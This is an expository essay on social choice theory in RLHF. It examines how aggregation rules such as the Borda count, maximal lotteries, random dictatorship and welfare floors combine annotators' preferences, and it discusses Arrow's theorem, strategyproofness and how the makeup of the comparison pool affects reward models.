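When majorities form a cycle, a maximal lottery makes the system's behaviour random, so two people who ask the same question can get contradictory answers. That matters little if the question is about a favourite colour, but would be hard to defend if it is about whether two medicines are safe together. The randomness also doesn't give each group a share of the answers. In the running example, the two people who prefer A get B every time.

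Under majority rule, a small change in support can also reverse the outcome. If 51 per cent of people prefer B to A, the maximal lottery always picks B, and if support falls to 49 per cent, it always picks A. When 51 per cent of a population prefers B, a random sample of 1,000 labels on this pair would still show a majority for A about a quarter of the time. A penalty for moving away from the original model makes the switch more gradual but doesn't correct a wrong majority in the sample.

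Near-copies of an answer can cause a similar jump. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries but near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose A and B tie, so any mixture of them is a maximal lottery. If we add a version of B with one word changed, and it ties with B but beats A by one vote, a maximal lottery can never pick A.

Majority margins count people without regard to what they stand to gain or lose. This is the most serious drawback of majority rule, and the Borda count shares it. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery also leave out the Pell Grant.

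## Which formal conditions do the rules meet, and can annotators game them?

Examples can show that a rule behaves badly for one set of preferences, but not whether another rule would always behave well. To find out, social choice theorists write down conditions a good rule should meet and prove which rules, if any, meet all of them.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

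1. The rule produces a complete and transitive collective ranking whatever rankings people have (unrestricted domain).
2. If everyone ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking (unanimity).
3. The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
4. Nobody's ranking always becomes the collective ranking regardless of what the others think (no dictator).

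Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. The economist John Geanakoplos gives a short proof that any rule meeting the first three has a dictator. If everyone ranks B either first or last, though not necessarily all the same way, the collective ranking must also put B first or last. Otherwise, it would put some option A at least as high as B and another option C no higher than B. If everyone then moved C above A, nobody's order of A and B, or of B and C, would change, because B is at one end of every ranking. By independence, the collective ranking would still have to put A at least as high as C. But unanimity would require it to put C above A, as everyone now does.

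Next, start with B last in every ranking and move it to first place one person at a time. B begins at the bottom of the collective ranking and ends at the top, so it must jump from bottom to top when some person, say Ann, moves it. Suppose Ann now ranks A above B and B above C, while everyone before her still has B first and everyone after her has B last. Each person orders A and B as they did just before Ann's move, when B was at the bottom, so A is collectively above B. Each person orders B and C as they did just after her move, when B was at the top, so B is collectively above C. A is therefore collectively above C, however the others rank A and C. By independence, Ann's ranking of A and C decides their collective order wherever people rank B, and a similar argument covers the pairs that include B.

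Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions but fails the first, because majority preferences can form a cycle. The Borda count fails the third. In the running example, A wins by 7 points to 6. If the two people who rank the answers A, C, B change their ranking to A, B, C, then B wins by 8 to 7, although everyone still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

A sum of utilities meets all four conditions if we restate them for utilities. For example, we can compare answers A and B using only people's utilities for those two answers. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the sum because the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. But by Sen's result from the third section, the sum avoids the impossibility only if utilities are comparable between people, and pairwise labels don't provide comparable utilities.

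### Does the theorem rule out aligning a model with everyone?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra used impossibility theorems to argue that no unique voting procedure can align AI systems democratically through RLHF. He also argued that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible because it will always violate some individual's private ethical preferences.

The second conclusion relies on a 1970 theorem by Sen. Suppose a prude and a libertine disagree about who should read an erotic novel. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each person decides what he reads, the prude's preference ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it, and the libertine's preference ranks the libertine reading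 it above nobody reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so the three outcomes form a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both unanimity and a private sphere for at least two people.

Mishra is right that "universal alignment" is impossible if it means meeting all these conditions for every possible set of preferences, but that is a very demanding standard. Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent RLHF from producing a collective ranking, since the Borda count produces one by giving up independence. The theorem also doesn't show how often real preferences cause trouble, and it doesn't apply to developers who collect comparable utilities. Sen's problem arises when one collective choice has to settle private matters, so letting each user decide how the assistant talks to them removes much of it. Mishra himself recommends aligning systems more narrowly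 with particular groups of users. He also recommends that developers disclose their voting rules, which is sensible whether or not a perfect rule exists.

### Conditions that single out the Borda count

Other theorems identify the one rule that meets a given list of conditions. In 1974 Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners that meets four conditions. It treats all options alike. With only one voter, it picks that person's favourite. If voters split evenly between every two options, all the options tie (cancellation). And if two separate groups have some winners in common, those are the winners when the groups combine (consistency).

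A developer who merges labels from two groups of annotators would find consistency attractive, but majority rules don't have it. Suppose six new people join the five in the running example, two with each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The six form a symmetrical cycle, so any rule that treats all people equally and all answers equally must produce a three-way tie for this group. The original five have B as their Condorcet winner, so consistency requires B to win in the combined group. But in that group A beats B by 6 votes to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so a majority rule picks A. The Borda count gives each answer another 6 points, so A stays ahead as before.

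A defender of majority rule can deny that the six people's votes should cancel out, since four of them prefer A to B. Young's theorem doesn't settle this, but it shows that the disagreement is about whether a cycle is a tie or contains information that should count when new voters are added.

The economist Eric Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) that Arrow's independence condition is too strong. The condition prevents spoilers, candidates who change the result by splitting a rival's support, but it also prevents a rule from using evidence of how strongly people feel. Maskin's weaker condition lets the collective order of A and B depend on how each person orders them and how many options that person ranks between them. When the two people above moved C below B, they reduced the gap between A and B from two places to one,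 so the weaker condition allows the result to change.

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition, Arrow's other conditions, a mild consistency requirement, and three conditions that Kenneth May used in 1952 to characterise majority rule between two options. May's conditions require the rule to treat people alike, treat options alike, and respond to extra support.

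The argument depends on how well the number of options ranked between two others measures the strength of someone's preference. Candidates in an election are usually few and distinct, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles. The number of versions of each depends on sampling and filtering as well as on anyone's preferences. Every paraphrase of C would widen the gap between A and B for the two people who rank C between them, even though they care no more about the choice. So Maskin's condition suits a pool curated to contain substantively different answers, but I don't think it suits raw samples from a model, for which Arrow's stricter condition offers protection that Maskin's gives up.

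### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count does meet Arrow's unanimity condition, because an answer that everyone ranks above another gets more points from every person. A reward model that can set each answer's score independently therefore respects unanimous preferences too. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this guarantee can fail when a reward model has to score answers from their features.

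In linear social choice, each answer has a list of numerical features, each person's utility is a weighted sum of these features, and the reward model must also be a weighted sum of them. For a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss, the fitted model can rank an answer below one that everybody thinks is worse.

In a small example, five annotators judge answers by length and number of sources. Three like long answers and two like short ones. All five slightly prefer more sources when the length is the same, and 20 sources matter as much to them as 100 words. They first compare three answers.

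| Answer | Words | Sources | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 | 20 | 0.54 |
| Q | 200 | 0 | 0.27 |
| R | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five people prefer the longer answer in every pair, so the best scores rise in equal steps. But P is 300 words longer than Q, while Q is only 100 words longer than R. Fitting Q's score requires a weight of 0.27 per 100 words, which would put P at 1.09. Only the other feature can bring P down to 0.54, so each source gets a weight of about −0.027. A fourth answer, S, has 100 words like R, but it has one source and R has none. All five people prefer S to R, but the reward model scores R higher.

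Asking the annotators about S as well doesn't necessarily help. If they compare all six pairs equally often, the fitted model still puts S below R, by about 0.009. The unanimous label raises the weight on sources, but only weakly because S and R are so similar, and the five disputed comparisons lower it. If S had two sources instead of one, the unanimous comparison would be strong enough to put S above R.

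Making the model more flexible doesn't remove the problem in general, though it could solve this particular example. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They construct a set of answers on which the model can match the best unrestricted scores exactly, then split one answer into two nearly identical ones that everyone ranks in the same order. The trained model follows the trend of the other answers and ranks this pair in the wrong order. The number of answers in the construction grows roughly as the square of the degree or the cube of the width. These are existence proofs, and neither paper estimates how often a real reward model reverses a unanimous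 preference.

Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more for training on a short list of written principles, where each principle is treated as a voter. An answer could then get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

Ge and colleagues show that training on majority labels doesn't fix this. It restores agreement with the majority ranking when one exists and the features allow it, but every linear rule that uses only majority preferences violates unanimity in some case. Their own rule builds the ranking from the top down, giving each position to the answer with the most majority wins among those the features allow there. It excludes rankings that reverse a unanimous preference. The linear method in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* produced fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model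 on synthetic and real data, but didn't eliminate them.

Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. For linear reward models, they prove that ordinary training respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all the differences between answers have the same length. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths differ. Their conditions exclude imbalances like the one in the example above, where P differs from Q and R far more than S differs from R. Developers can rescale the lengths during training, but they may need to collect new comparisons to even out the directions. Even with perfectly balanced data, training can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

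### Burying a rival

With the Borda count, some annotators can get a result they prefer by lying about their rankings. Suppose the two people who prefer A really rank the answers A, B, C, so that B wins if everyone is honest. If both of them pretend to rank B last, the rankings match those in the running example, and A wins. Voting theorists call this burying.

One annotator acting alone could only force a tie, but with a longer list, a false ranking can take more points from an answer. If we add an answer D that everyone honestly ranks last, B leads A by 13 points to 12. One person who prefers A can then report the ranking A, C, D, B, which takes 2 points from B and lets A win by 12 to 11. An annotator who labels pairs can do the same by choosing C and D whenever they appear against B.

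Burying B wouldn't help these people under majority rule, since B would still beat both A and C by three votes to two. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a rule always picks a single winner and at least three options can win, either the rule has a dictator or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain this way.

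### When honest labels are the best strategy

Siththaranjan and colleagues thought that RLHF could give annotators a reason to lie about their preferences, because it implicitly uses the Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites their warning. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that RLHF with anonymous, pooled labels is strategyproof under certain assumptions.

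The two claims concern different kinds of system. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider one that receives two options and has to choose between them, which it does at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. What matters to each person is their average utility from these choices. Training makes each answer's average predicted chance of winning equal to its Borda score. If the system faces every pair of m answers equally often, person i's average utility is therefore

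$$\frac{2}{m}\sum_{y} u_i(y)\,\text{Borda}(y)$$

Suppose the two people who prefer A have utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. If one of them falsely labels C as better than B, some of B's Borda score moves to C and nothing else changes. In the formula, this replaces part of an answer worth 6 with one worth 0, so the lie can only hurt the person who tells it.

A system that writes its own answers is different, because people then care about which answer ranks first. The table compares their average utility when they label honestly with their average utility when both bury B. In the rows about writing, the original model gives each answer a third of the time, and β is the training strength from the second section.

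| What the trained system does | Honest labels | Both bury B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two answers, all pairs equally common | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Chooses only between A and B | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Writes an answer, β = 1 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Writes an answer, β = 5 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Always writes the highest-scoring answer | 6 | 10 |

The theorem covers the case in the first row. The second row shows why Wojtowicz and colleagues need matched queries, meaning that the system faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training. If the system only chooses between A and B, an annotator can lie about C without losing anything, and the lie raises A's chance of winning from 40 to 58 per cent. In the last three rows, lying hurts the annotator a little when training is gentle but helps a lot when it is strong. The warning about the Borda count therefore still matters for chatbot developers. The theorem is a much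 better fit for a system that chooses which of two patients gets a kidney.

It also requires every person's utility to be a weighted sum of the same features that the reward model uses. Training only matches average votes along those features, so if people care about something else, a false label could have effects that the formula doesn't capture. The labels must also be free of error, because an annotator whose honest choices are partly random could gain by exaggerating, always picking the option they prefer.

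Under these assumptions, each person's average utility is the same as if a randomly drawn annotator made each choice. The fitted model can still be wrong about individual pairs, so only the averages match. If each annotator is equally likely to label any kind of pair, the outcome is equivalent to a random dictatorship, which draws one person and follows that person's preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also call this rule unanimous, but they mean that it picks the best option when everyone has identical preferences. That doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues, whose annotators agree about one pair and disagree about others.

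### What it costs to remove the incentive to lie

A random dictatorship gives people no reason to exaggerate because it ignores how much they care. In the Pell Grant example, an AI following this rule would mention the grant one time in five, since a fifth of students want to hear about it. This would raise mean utility by 0.24, compared with 1.2 for always mentioning it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is unbounded. In their data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because small groups with very strong preferences didn't face large majorities with weak opposing ones.

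Kleine Buening and colleagues prove more generally that, with k annotators, no strategyproof method for choosing among many answers can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. Suppose five people each have a different favourite answer, worth 10 to them and nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise answer at 9. The compromise gives a total of 45, while any one person's favourite gives 10. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance can only mix dictatorships with rules restricted to two fixed options. A dictatorship never picks the compromise because it always picks one person's favourite, and when there are many possible compromises, a rule restricted to two fixed options will probably leave out the right one.

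They also show that annotators can game a method that ignores incentives, such as one that estimates each person's utility function and maximises the sum. Suppose answer a has ½ of each of two good features, while answer b has ¾ of the first and none of the second. Ann cares only about the first feature and Ben only about the second. If both report honestly, the method selects a, with a total utility of 1 against ¾, and Ann gets ½. But if Ann pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the reported totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b. The method then selects b, and Ann gets ¾. In a larger example, a single annotator who falsely claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody can destroy almost all the welfare.

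The proposed remedy, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of the weight each person gives to each feature, which means finding the weights that make that person's labels most probable. It then takes the median across people. The system chooses the behaviour that does best in the worst case, given the uncertainty in those estimates. If three people's weights on a feature are −3, −1 and 2, the median is −1, and it stays there if the third person claims 200 instead of 2.

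This works only if the system can adjust every feature independently. Ann's lie worked because the available answers forced a trade-off between the two features. Many real features conflict in the same way, such as brevity and the number of sources cited. Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating people's weights can let someone gain slightly by lying. With d features and n labels from each person, the possible gain scales as √(d/n) if the labels cover the range of possible behaviour well.

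The welfare guarantee is harder to accept. One term in the bound grows as k√(d/n), so with 100 annotators it is small only if each labels far more than 10,000 comparisons. The method might do better than its bound, but the proof also assumes that the median approaches the mean as more people take part, as long as extreme weights are rare. This is false for a skewed population of any size. In the Pell Grant example, the mean weight on mentioning the grant is 1.2, but the median is −1, so the system leaves the grant out.

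## What happens when the aggregation rule is chosen on purpose?

A few research teams have chosen the aggregation rule deliberately instead of leaving it to the training loss. Their systems first learn what each person or group wants, then combine those preferences using the chosen rule.

### A food charity's Borda count

One of the earliest examples is WeBuildAI, a system that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019 for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to organisations serving people in need. The people involved have different ideas about what matters when choosing which organisation gets each donation. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, who reuse the data, 19 stakeholders each made 45 choices between two possible recipients, which differed in seven features such as distance, local poverty and the time since they last received a donation.

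The WeBuildAI team fitted a separate model to each stakeholder's choices. When a donation came in, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings. This Borda count therefore gave every stakeholder one full ballot, and the options were real organisations.

The team chose the Borda count partly for its simplicity and partly because it tolerates errors in the fitted models. Several of the same researchers proved in a companion paper that rules based on pairwise majorities are less robust to these errors, because a model is more likely to reverse two options that a person ranks close together than two that are far apart. Take a large population split like the five people in the running example, with 40 per cent ranking the answers A, C, B and 60 per cent B, A, C. Suppose the fitted models reverse neighbouring answers 30 per cent of the time, but a person's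 first and last choices only 10 per cent of the time. The models then predict that 46 per cent of people prefer B to A, instead of the true 60 per cent, and adding more people doesn't correct this. The errors mostly affect those who prefer B, because they rank A directly below it. The predicted Borda scores are 0.62 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.32 for C, which is still the true Borda order.

This is a good argument for the Borda count when the votes come from fitted models. But robustness only means that the system gets the same result it would have got with perfect models, which doesn't show that the Borda order is the right target.

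### Consensus statements under three welfare functions

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind tried social welfare functions on text in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They asked small groups of people in the UK political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits, and each person wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then used the group's opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might agree on. Across training and evaluation, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups.

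A reward model took the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and predicted how much that person would agree. This gave the system a predicted score for each group member on each of the 16 statements. It combined the scores with a social welfare function and showed people the top-ranked statement. Because the function only re-ranked finished statements, the researchers could switch between utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare without retraining.

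The utilitarian version worked fairly well. More than 70 per cent of the time, people preferred its statements to those the same model produced with prompting alone. They preferred their favourite of its statements to their favourite of the other members' opinions 65 per cent of the time, although those members hadn't been trying to write a consensus. When a group was split on the original question, one of the statements won at least mild agreement from everybody in about 41 per cent of cases. When the system left out some people's opinions without telling them, those people rated the statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than the people whose opinions it had used.

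The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues selected statements under each of the three functions, had groups rate them, and scored the ratings by all three. The egalitarian choice should have had the highest minimum rating, for example, but neither that nor any other expected advantage appeared. In the only comparison that clearly differed from chance, the utilitarian statement had a higher minimum rating than the egalitarian one.

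Bakker and colleagues suggest that utilitarian selection had already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters, which left little room for the other functions to improve it. This is plausible because a language model can write new options. In Case 3 of the running example, the welfare functions disagreed because neither A nor B was good for everyone. An answer worth 9 to all five people would have won under all three.

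The 16 drafts may also have been too similar. They came from one model that the researchers had fine-tuned on well-written consensus statements. In a regression on people's ratings, this fine-tuning had an effect of 0.40, while selecting the best of 16 drafts instead of taking a single one added only 0.12. If selection matters this little, a difference between two selection methods will be hard to detect in groups of four or five.

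A technical problem may also have weakened the egalitarian function. The reward model learned only from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so training never determined whether one person's score of 2 meant more agreement than another person's score of 1. The minimum, unlike the sum, depends on comparing score levels between people, so the egalitarian function may have protected whoever had the lowest baseline score rather than whoever disagreed most. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable between people. The null result shows only that this system was insensitive to the welfare function.

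### Raising the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the egalitarian function as its training objective. It begins with several reward models, one for each hidden group of annotators. It assigns each annotator to the group whose model best predicts that person's labels, refits each model to its own group's labels, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of training the language model, it calculates the average reward each group gets from the current model's answers and adjusts the model to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average.

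This method should help a minority that ordinary RLHF outvotes, because the size of a group no longer counts. But its result depends on where each group's scale starts. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students gain 10 when the assistant mentions the grant and high-income students lose 1. If both groups score 0 when the grant isn't mentioned, any mention makes high-income students the worst-off group, so the egalitarian optimum is never to mention it. If high-income students instead start at 5, the optimum is to mention it 45 per cent of the time, which gives both groups an average of about 4.5. If they start at 12, low-income students are always the worst-off group, so the assistant should always mention the grant.

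All three versions produce the same pairwise comparisons, so a developer has to decide how well off each group is to begin with, and this decision can matter more than any label.

### Multi-party RLHF

Zhong and colleagues developed a method for data in which each comparison records which party it came from. A party can be an individual or a group of stakeholders. The first version dates from March 2024, and the method has the following steps:

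1. Describe each answer by a list of features, and assume that each party's reward is a weighted sum of them. The parties may weight the features differently, but their weights all have to be combinations of a few shared patterns.
2. Fit all the parties' weights together by maximum likelihood, so that every party's labels help to identify the shared patterns.
3. Around each party's estimated weights, draw a confidence set of other weights that the data can't rule out.
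4. For each possible policy (a choice of answer for every prompt), calculate social welfare using the least favourable weights in the confidence sets, and select the policy for which this pessimistic figure is highest.

The last step guards against answers that look good only because the data say little about them. It works with the Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian function, and Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for all three. With high probability, the loss in welfare compared with the best policy is at most a constant times

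$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here n is the number of comparisons from each party, M the number of parties, d the number of features, r the number of shared patterns and δ the probability that the bound fails. Four times as much data halves the bound. Adding parties also lowers it, because the shared patterns are learned from all the parties' data. With 1,000 features and five patterns, going from 10 parties to 1,000 reduces the bound by a factor of about nine.

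An egalitarian developer may need more data than a utilitarian one, because C* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, and the best policy depends on the welfare function. If annotators rarely saw the compromise answers that an egalitarian would choose, C* will be larger for the egalitarian. The theorem also requires n to be much larger than d, so with 1,000 features each party has to supply well over 1,000 comparisons. That's feasible for a large stakeholder group but not for most individual annotators.

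Zhong and colleagues tested the Nash version in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, nine possible answers and between 150 and 3,000 comparisons from each party (half of the parties supplied twice as many). They compared it with a single reward model trained on the pooled labels. The pooled model's welfare loss stayed large no matter how much data it received. Giving every party equal total weight in the pool didn't solve this, because one reward model couldn't represent three clusters with different preferences. The Nash policy also did better than the pooled one on utilitarian and egalitarian welfare, and its losses were more evenly spread across parties. However, the simulated parties followed the linear model that the method assumes.

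The method also needs a zero point for utility. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's reward to keep the values positive, and they acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies.

### Welfare floors

The most detailed comparison of aggregation rules on real preferences is in the August 2026 paper by Wojtowicz and colleagues. It uses the Community Alignment dataset, in which people from five countries compared answers from language models. The researchers kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, converted each answer into 15 interpretable features, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each annotator's choices. The 15 fitted weights serve as that annotator's utility function.

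They then calculated how well off each annotator would be if a system chose between the pairs of answers in the dataset. A person's welfare is the average, over all pairs, of

$$\big(\text{utility of first answer} - \text{utility of second}\big)\times\big(\text{chance of choosing the first} - \tfrac12\big)$$

A person would therefore get zero if the system tossed a coin every time. Anyone below zero is harmed, in the sense that they would have done better with coin tosses.

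We can compare the rules using a system that only has to choose between the Pell Grant answer and the answer without it, for the same students as before.

| Rule | Chance of mentioning the grant | Low-income students | High-income students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 100% | 5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| RLHF with consistent labels, or random dictatorship | 20% | −3 | 0.3 | −0.36 |
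| Floor of −0.1 for everyone | 60% | 1 | −0.1 | 0.12 |
| Floor of 0 for everyone | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A welfare floor maximises total utility while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a set level. In this example it greatly reduces total utility, because every gain for one group is a loss for the other. But the floor applies to a person's average welfare over everything the system does. Suppose a second question is equally common, and the better answer to it gives high-income students a utility of 2 and low-income students −1. The utilitarian optimum then gives low-income students an average of 2.25 and high-income students 0.25, so a floor of 0 does not reduce total utility.

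Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. Under the floor of −0.1 in the table, high-income students count as if they were 200 per cent of the population instead of 80 per cent. This extra weight of 1.2 is also the rate at which average welfare falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor from −0.5, where it has no effect, to −0.1 lowers average welfare by 0.48, from 0.6 to 0.12.

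### What happened to 2,387 annotators

On the Community Alignment data, the utilitarian optimum, anonymous RLHF and random dictatorship (which follows a randomly drawn annotator) all left some annotators with welfare below zero. Under the utilitarian optimum, people lose if their preferences mostly run against the average, and people with larger fitted weights have more influence on that average. Under the other two rules, people lose if they are often outvoted, and they lose most if they also care a lot. Under all three rules, the more consistently people chose, the more their welfare differed.

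Under random dictatorship, average welfare was 26 per cent below the best achievable. Wojtowicz and colleagues repeated the calculation on three other datasets, including the one from the food charity.

| Dataset | Average welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points |
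| Food charity | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

A gap of 60 points means the average pair splits people 80 to 20. Random dictatorship follows the majority only 80 per cent of the time on such a pair, so it achieves 60 per cent of what always following the majority would. If the size of the majority were unrelated to how much was at stake, the loss on Community Alignment would be at least 40 per cent. In all four datasets, the actual loss is smaller than it would be under that assumption, which means majorities tend to be larger when more is at stake on average. The Pell Grant example has the opposite pattern. These losses are far from the unbounded worst case, but losing 42 per cent of welfare is still a large loss.

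In return, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the other rules when people chose consistently. RLHF was a distant second.

Floors removed the harm they were designed to remove. Average welfare fell further as the floor approached zero, because of a small number of annotators whose preferences conflicted most with everyone else's. If one of these annotators left the dataset, the system could move back towards the utilitarian optimum, and Wojtowicz and colleagues report that everyone else would benefit.

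This concentration makes individual floors risky to use with noisy estimates. Annotators made an average of 57 comparisons each, which isn't many for estimating 15 weights, and the fitted models correctly predicted about 75 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. The most extreme of the 2,387 estimates are probably extreme partly because of error, and they determine how large a trade-off a floor requires. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each annotator's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how much including each person helps or harms each other person. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Their method also allows floors for groups, which should be less affected because errors partly cancel out within a group.

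A floor can also reward exaggeration. If high-income students in the example claimed to lose 2 instead of 1, the plain sum would still favour always mentioning the grant. With a floor of −0.1, the lie would cut the chance of a mention from 60 to 55 per cent.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a softer version, in which people have to accept a loss if society gains enough. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how public-spirited they have to be. High-income students lose 1 for every 1.2 that the average student gains, so once the parameter reaches about 0.45, the assistant may always mention the grant.

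The results depend somewhat on how the researchers modelled utility. When they let the value of each feature rise or fall nonlinearly, annotators' welfare on Community Alignment correlated at 0.79 with the original figures, and a system built on the simpler model lost 4 per cent of average welfare. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on any of these rules or ask annotators whether they felt better off, so the accuracy of the welfare figures depends on how well the fitted preferences match annotators' actual ones.

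### What explicit rules need from the data

| Method | Whose label is it? | Judgements needed | How are people put on one scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | Known for each person | 45 from each person | Not needed for a Borda count |
| Bakker and colleagues | Known, with a written opinion | Ratings of several statements for each question | Assumed |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Person known, group inferred | Enough to assign each person to a group | Developer has to fix each group's starting score |
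| Zhong and colleagues | Known for each party | Many more than there are features | One fixed constant for all parties |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Known for each person | At least 20 from each person | By how consistently people choose |

All of these methods require a record of which labels came from the same person or party. Developers can use random identifiers instead of names, but they can't reconstruct the identifiers after discarding them. Anonymous RLHF responds only to the share of labels favouring each answer, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer with identifiers can change those shares by reweighting people, while keeping the rest of the training process. In the Pell Grant example, suppose people choose with the randomness of a Bradley-Terry model (η = 1 in the earlier table). The unweighted labels then favour the grant 42 per cent of the time. Increasing the low-income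 students' share of the weight from 20 to 68 per cent raises this to 77 per cent, the rate at which a single person with the population's average utilities would pick the grant.

Annotator identifiers are of little use if each person labels only one pair. Knowing that two people each preferred the shorter of two answers doesn't show whether they agree about anything else. Asking each person for dozens of judgements makes their preferences easier to estimate, but on a fixed budget it means asking fewer people.

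A common scale is the hardest requirement to meet, because comparisons can't provide one without a further assumption, however many are collected. Wojtowicz and colleagues in effect use consistency to set the scale, which favours careful annotators. Their fitting method also shrinks the weights of people who labelled less, so those people influence the average less. Setting each person's floor as a share of the most they could gain or lose avoids the problem for the floor, but not for the sum that the system maximises. Giving everyone the same range instead would turn the sum in the Pell Grant example into a majority vote.

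## How does the choice of answers to compare change the collective preference?

A Borda score is an average over competing answers as well as over people, so it can change when nobody has changed their mind. In the running example, two people rank the answers A, C, B and three rank them B, A, C. The calculations for these five people have assumed that all three answers are equally common in the comparison pool. Suppose instead that C makes up a share g of the pool and that A and B split the rest equally. If an answer drawn against itself counts as half a win, the scores are

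$$\text{Borda}(A) = \tfrac{1-g}{2}(0.5 + 0.4) + g = 0.45 + 0.55g$$

$$\text{Borda}(B) = \tfrac{1-g}{2}(0.6 + 0.5) + 0.6g = 0.55 + 0.05g$$

B scores higher than A when g is below 0.2, and A scores higher when g is above 0.2. An uneven split between A and B wouldn't move this threshold, because B's lead is always 0.1 − 0.5g. C determines which of the other two comes first, even though all five people prefer A to C. Arrow's independence condition, from the sixth section, would forbid this.

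The effect on a trained system can be large. Suppose the original model gives each answer a third of the time and β is 5, so the penalty for differing from that model is weak. The trained model then gives A 82 per cent of the time if C makes up a third of the pool, but gives B 74 per cent of the time if C makes up a tenth.

Neither the utilitarian comparison between A and B nor the majority preference for B over A depends on g. A has the higher total utility in Case 1 from the third section, and B has it in Case 2, however common C is. But a developer who uses fitted scores to estimate which answer has the higher utility can get a different result from a different pool. In the fourth section's example with answers D, E and F, RLHF ranked E above the much better D because F was 30,000 times as common as either. Gölz and colleagues note that making many copies of the common answer and sampling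 them all evenly would have the same effect.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the pool can distort the ranking in identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO training multiplies each answer's original probability by e raised to β times its Borda score. For some preferences with no majority cycle, the choice of pool can put the majority's favourite answer in any position except last. It can't come last because it wins at least half the time against every competitor, and the average Borda score across the pool is a half. For some other preferences without a cycle, no pool that includes every answer reproduces the full majority order.

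### Paraphrases as extra candidates

An election has a fixed list of candidates, but annotators see only samples from an infinite space of possible answers (Dai and Fleisig, 2024, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*). The language model that generates the samples therefore determines how many versions of each answer annotators compare.

Suppose C is a vague non-answer. If the model writes one version each of A, B and C, C is a third of the pool and A wins. If it writes three versions each of A and B but only one of C, C's share falls to a seventh and B wins. The five people learn nothing new from the extra versions, and would probably be indifferent between versions of the same answer.

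Developers can merge exact copies before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies are harder to handle and may affect rewards more as models paraphrase the same answer more fluently. Near-copies can also affect both the score of each answer in a group of similar answers and the total probability that the trained model assigns to the group.

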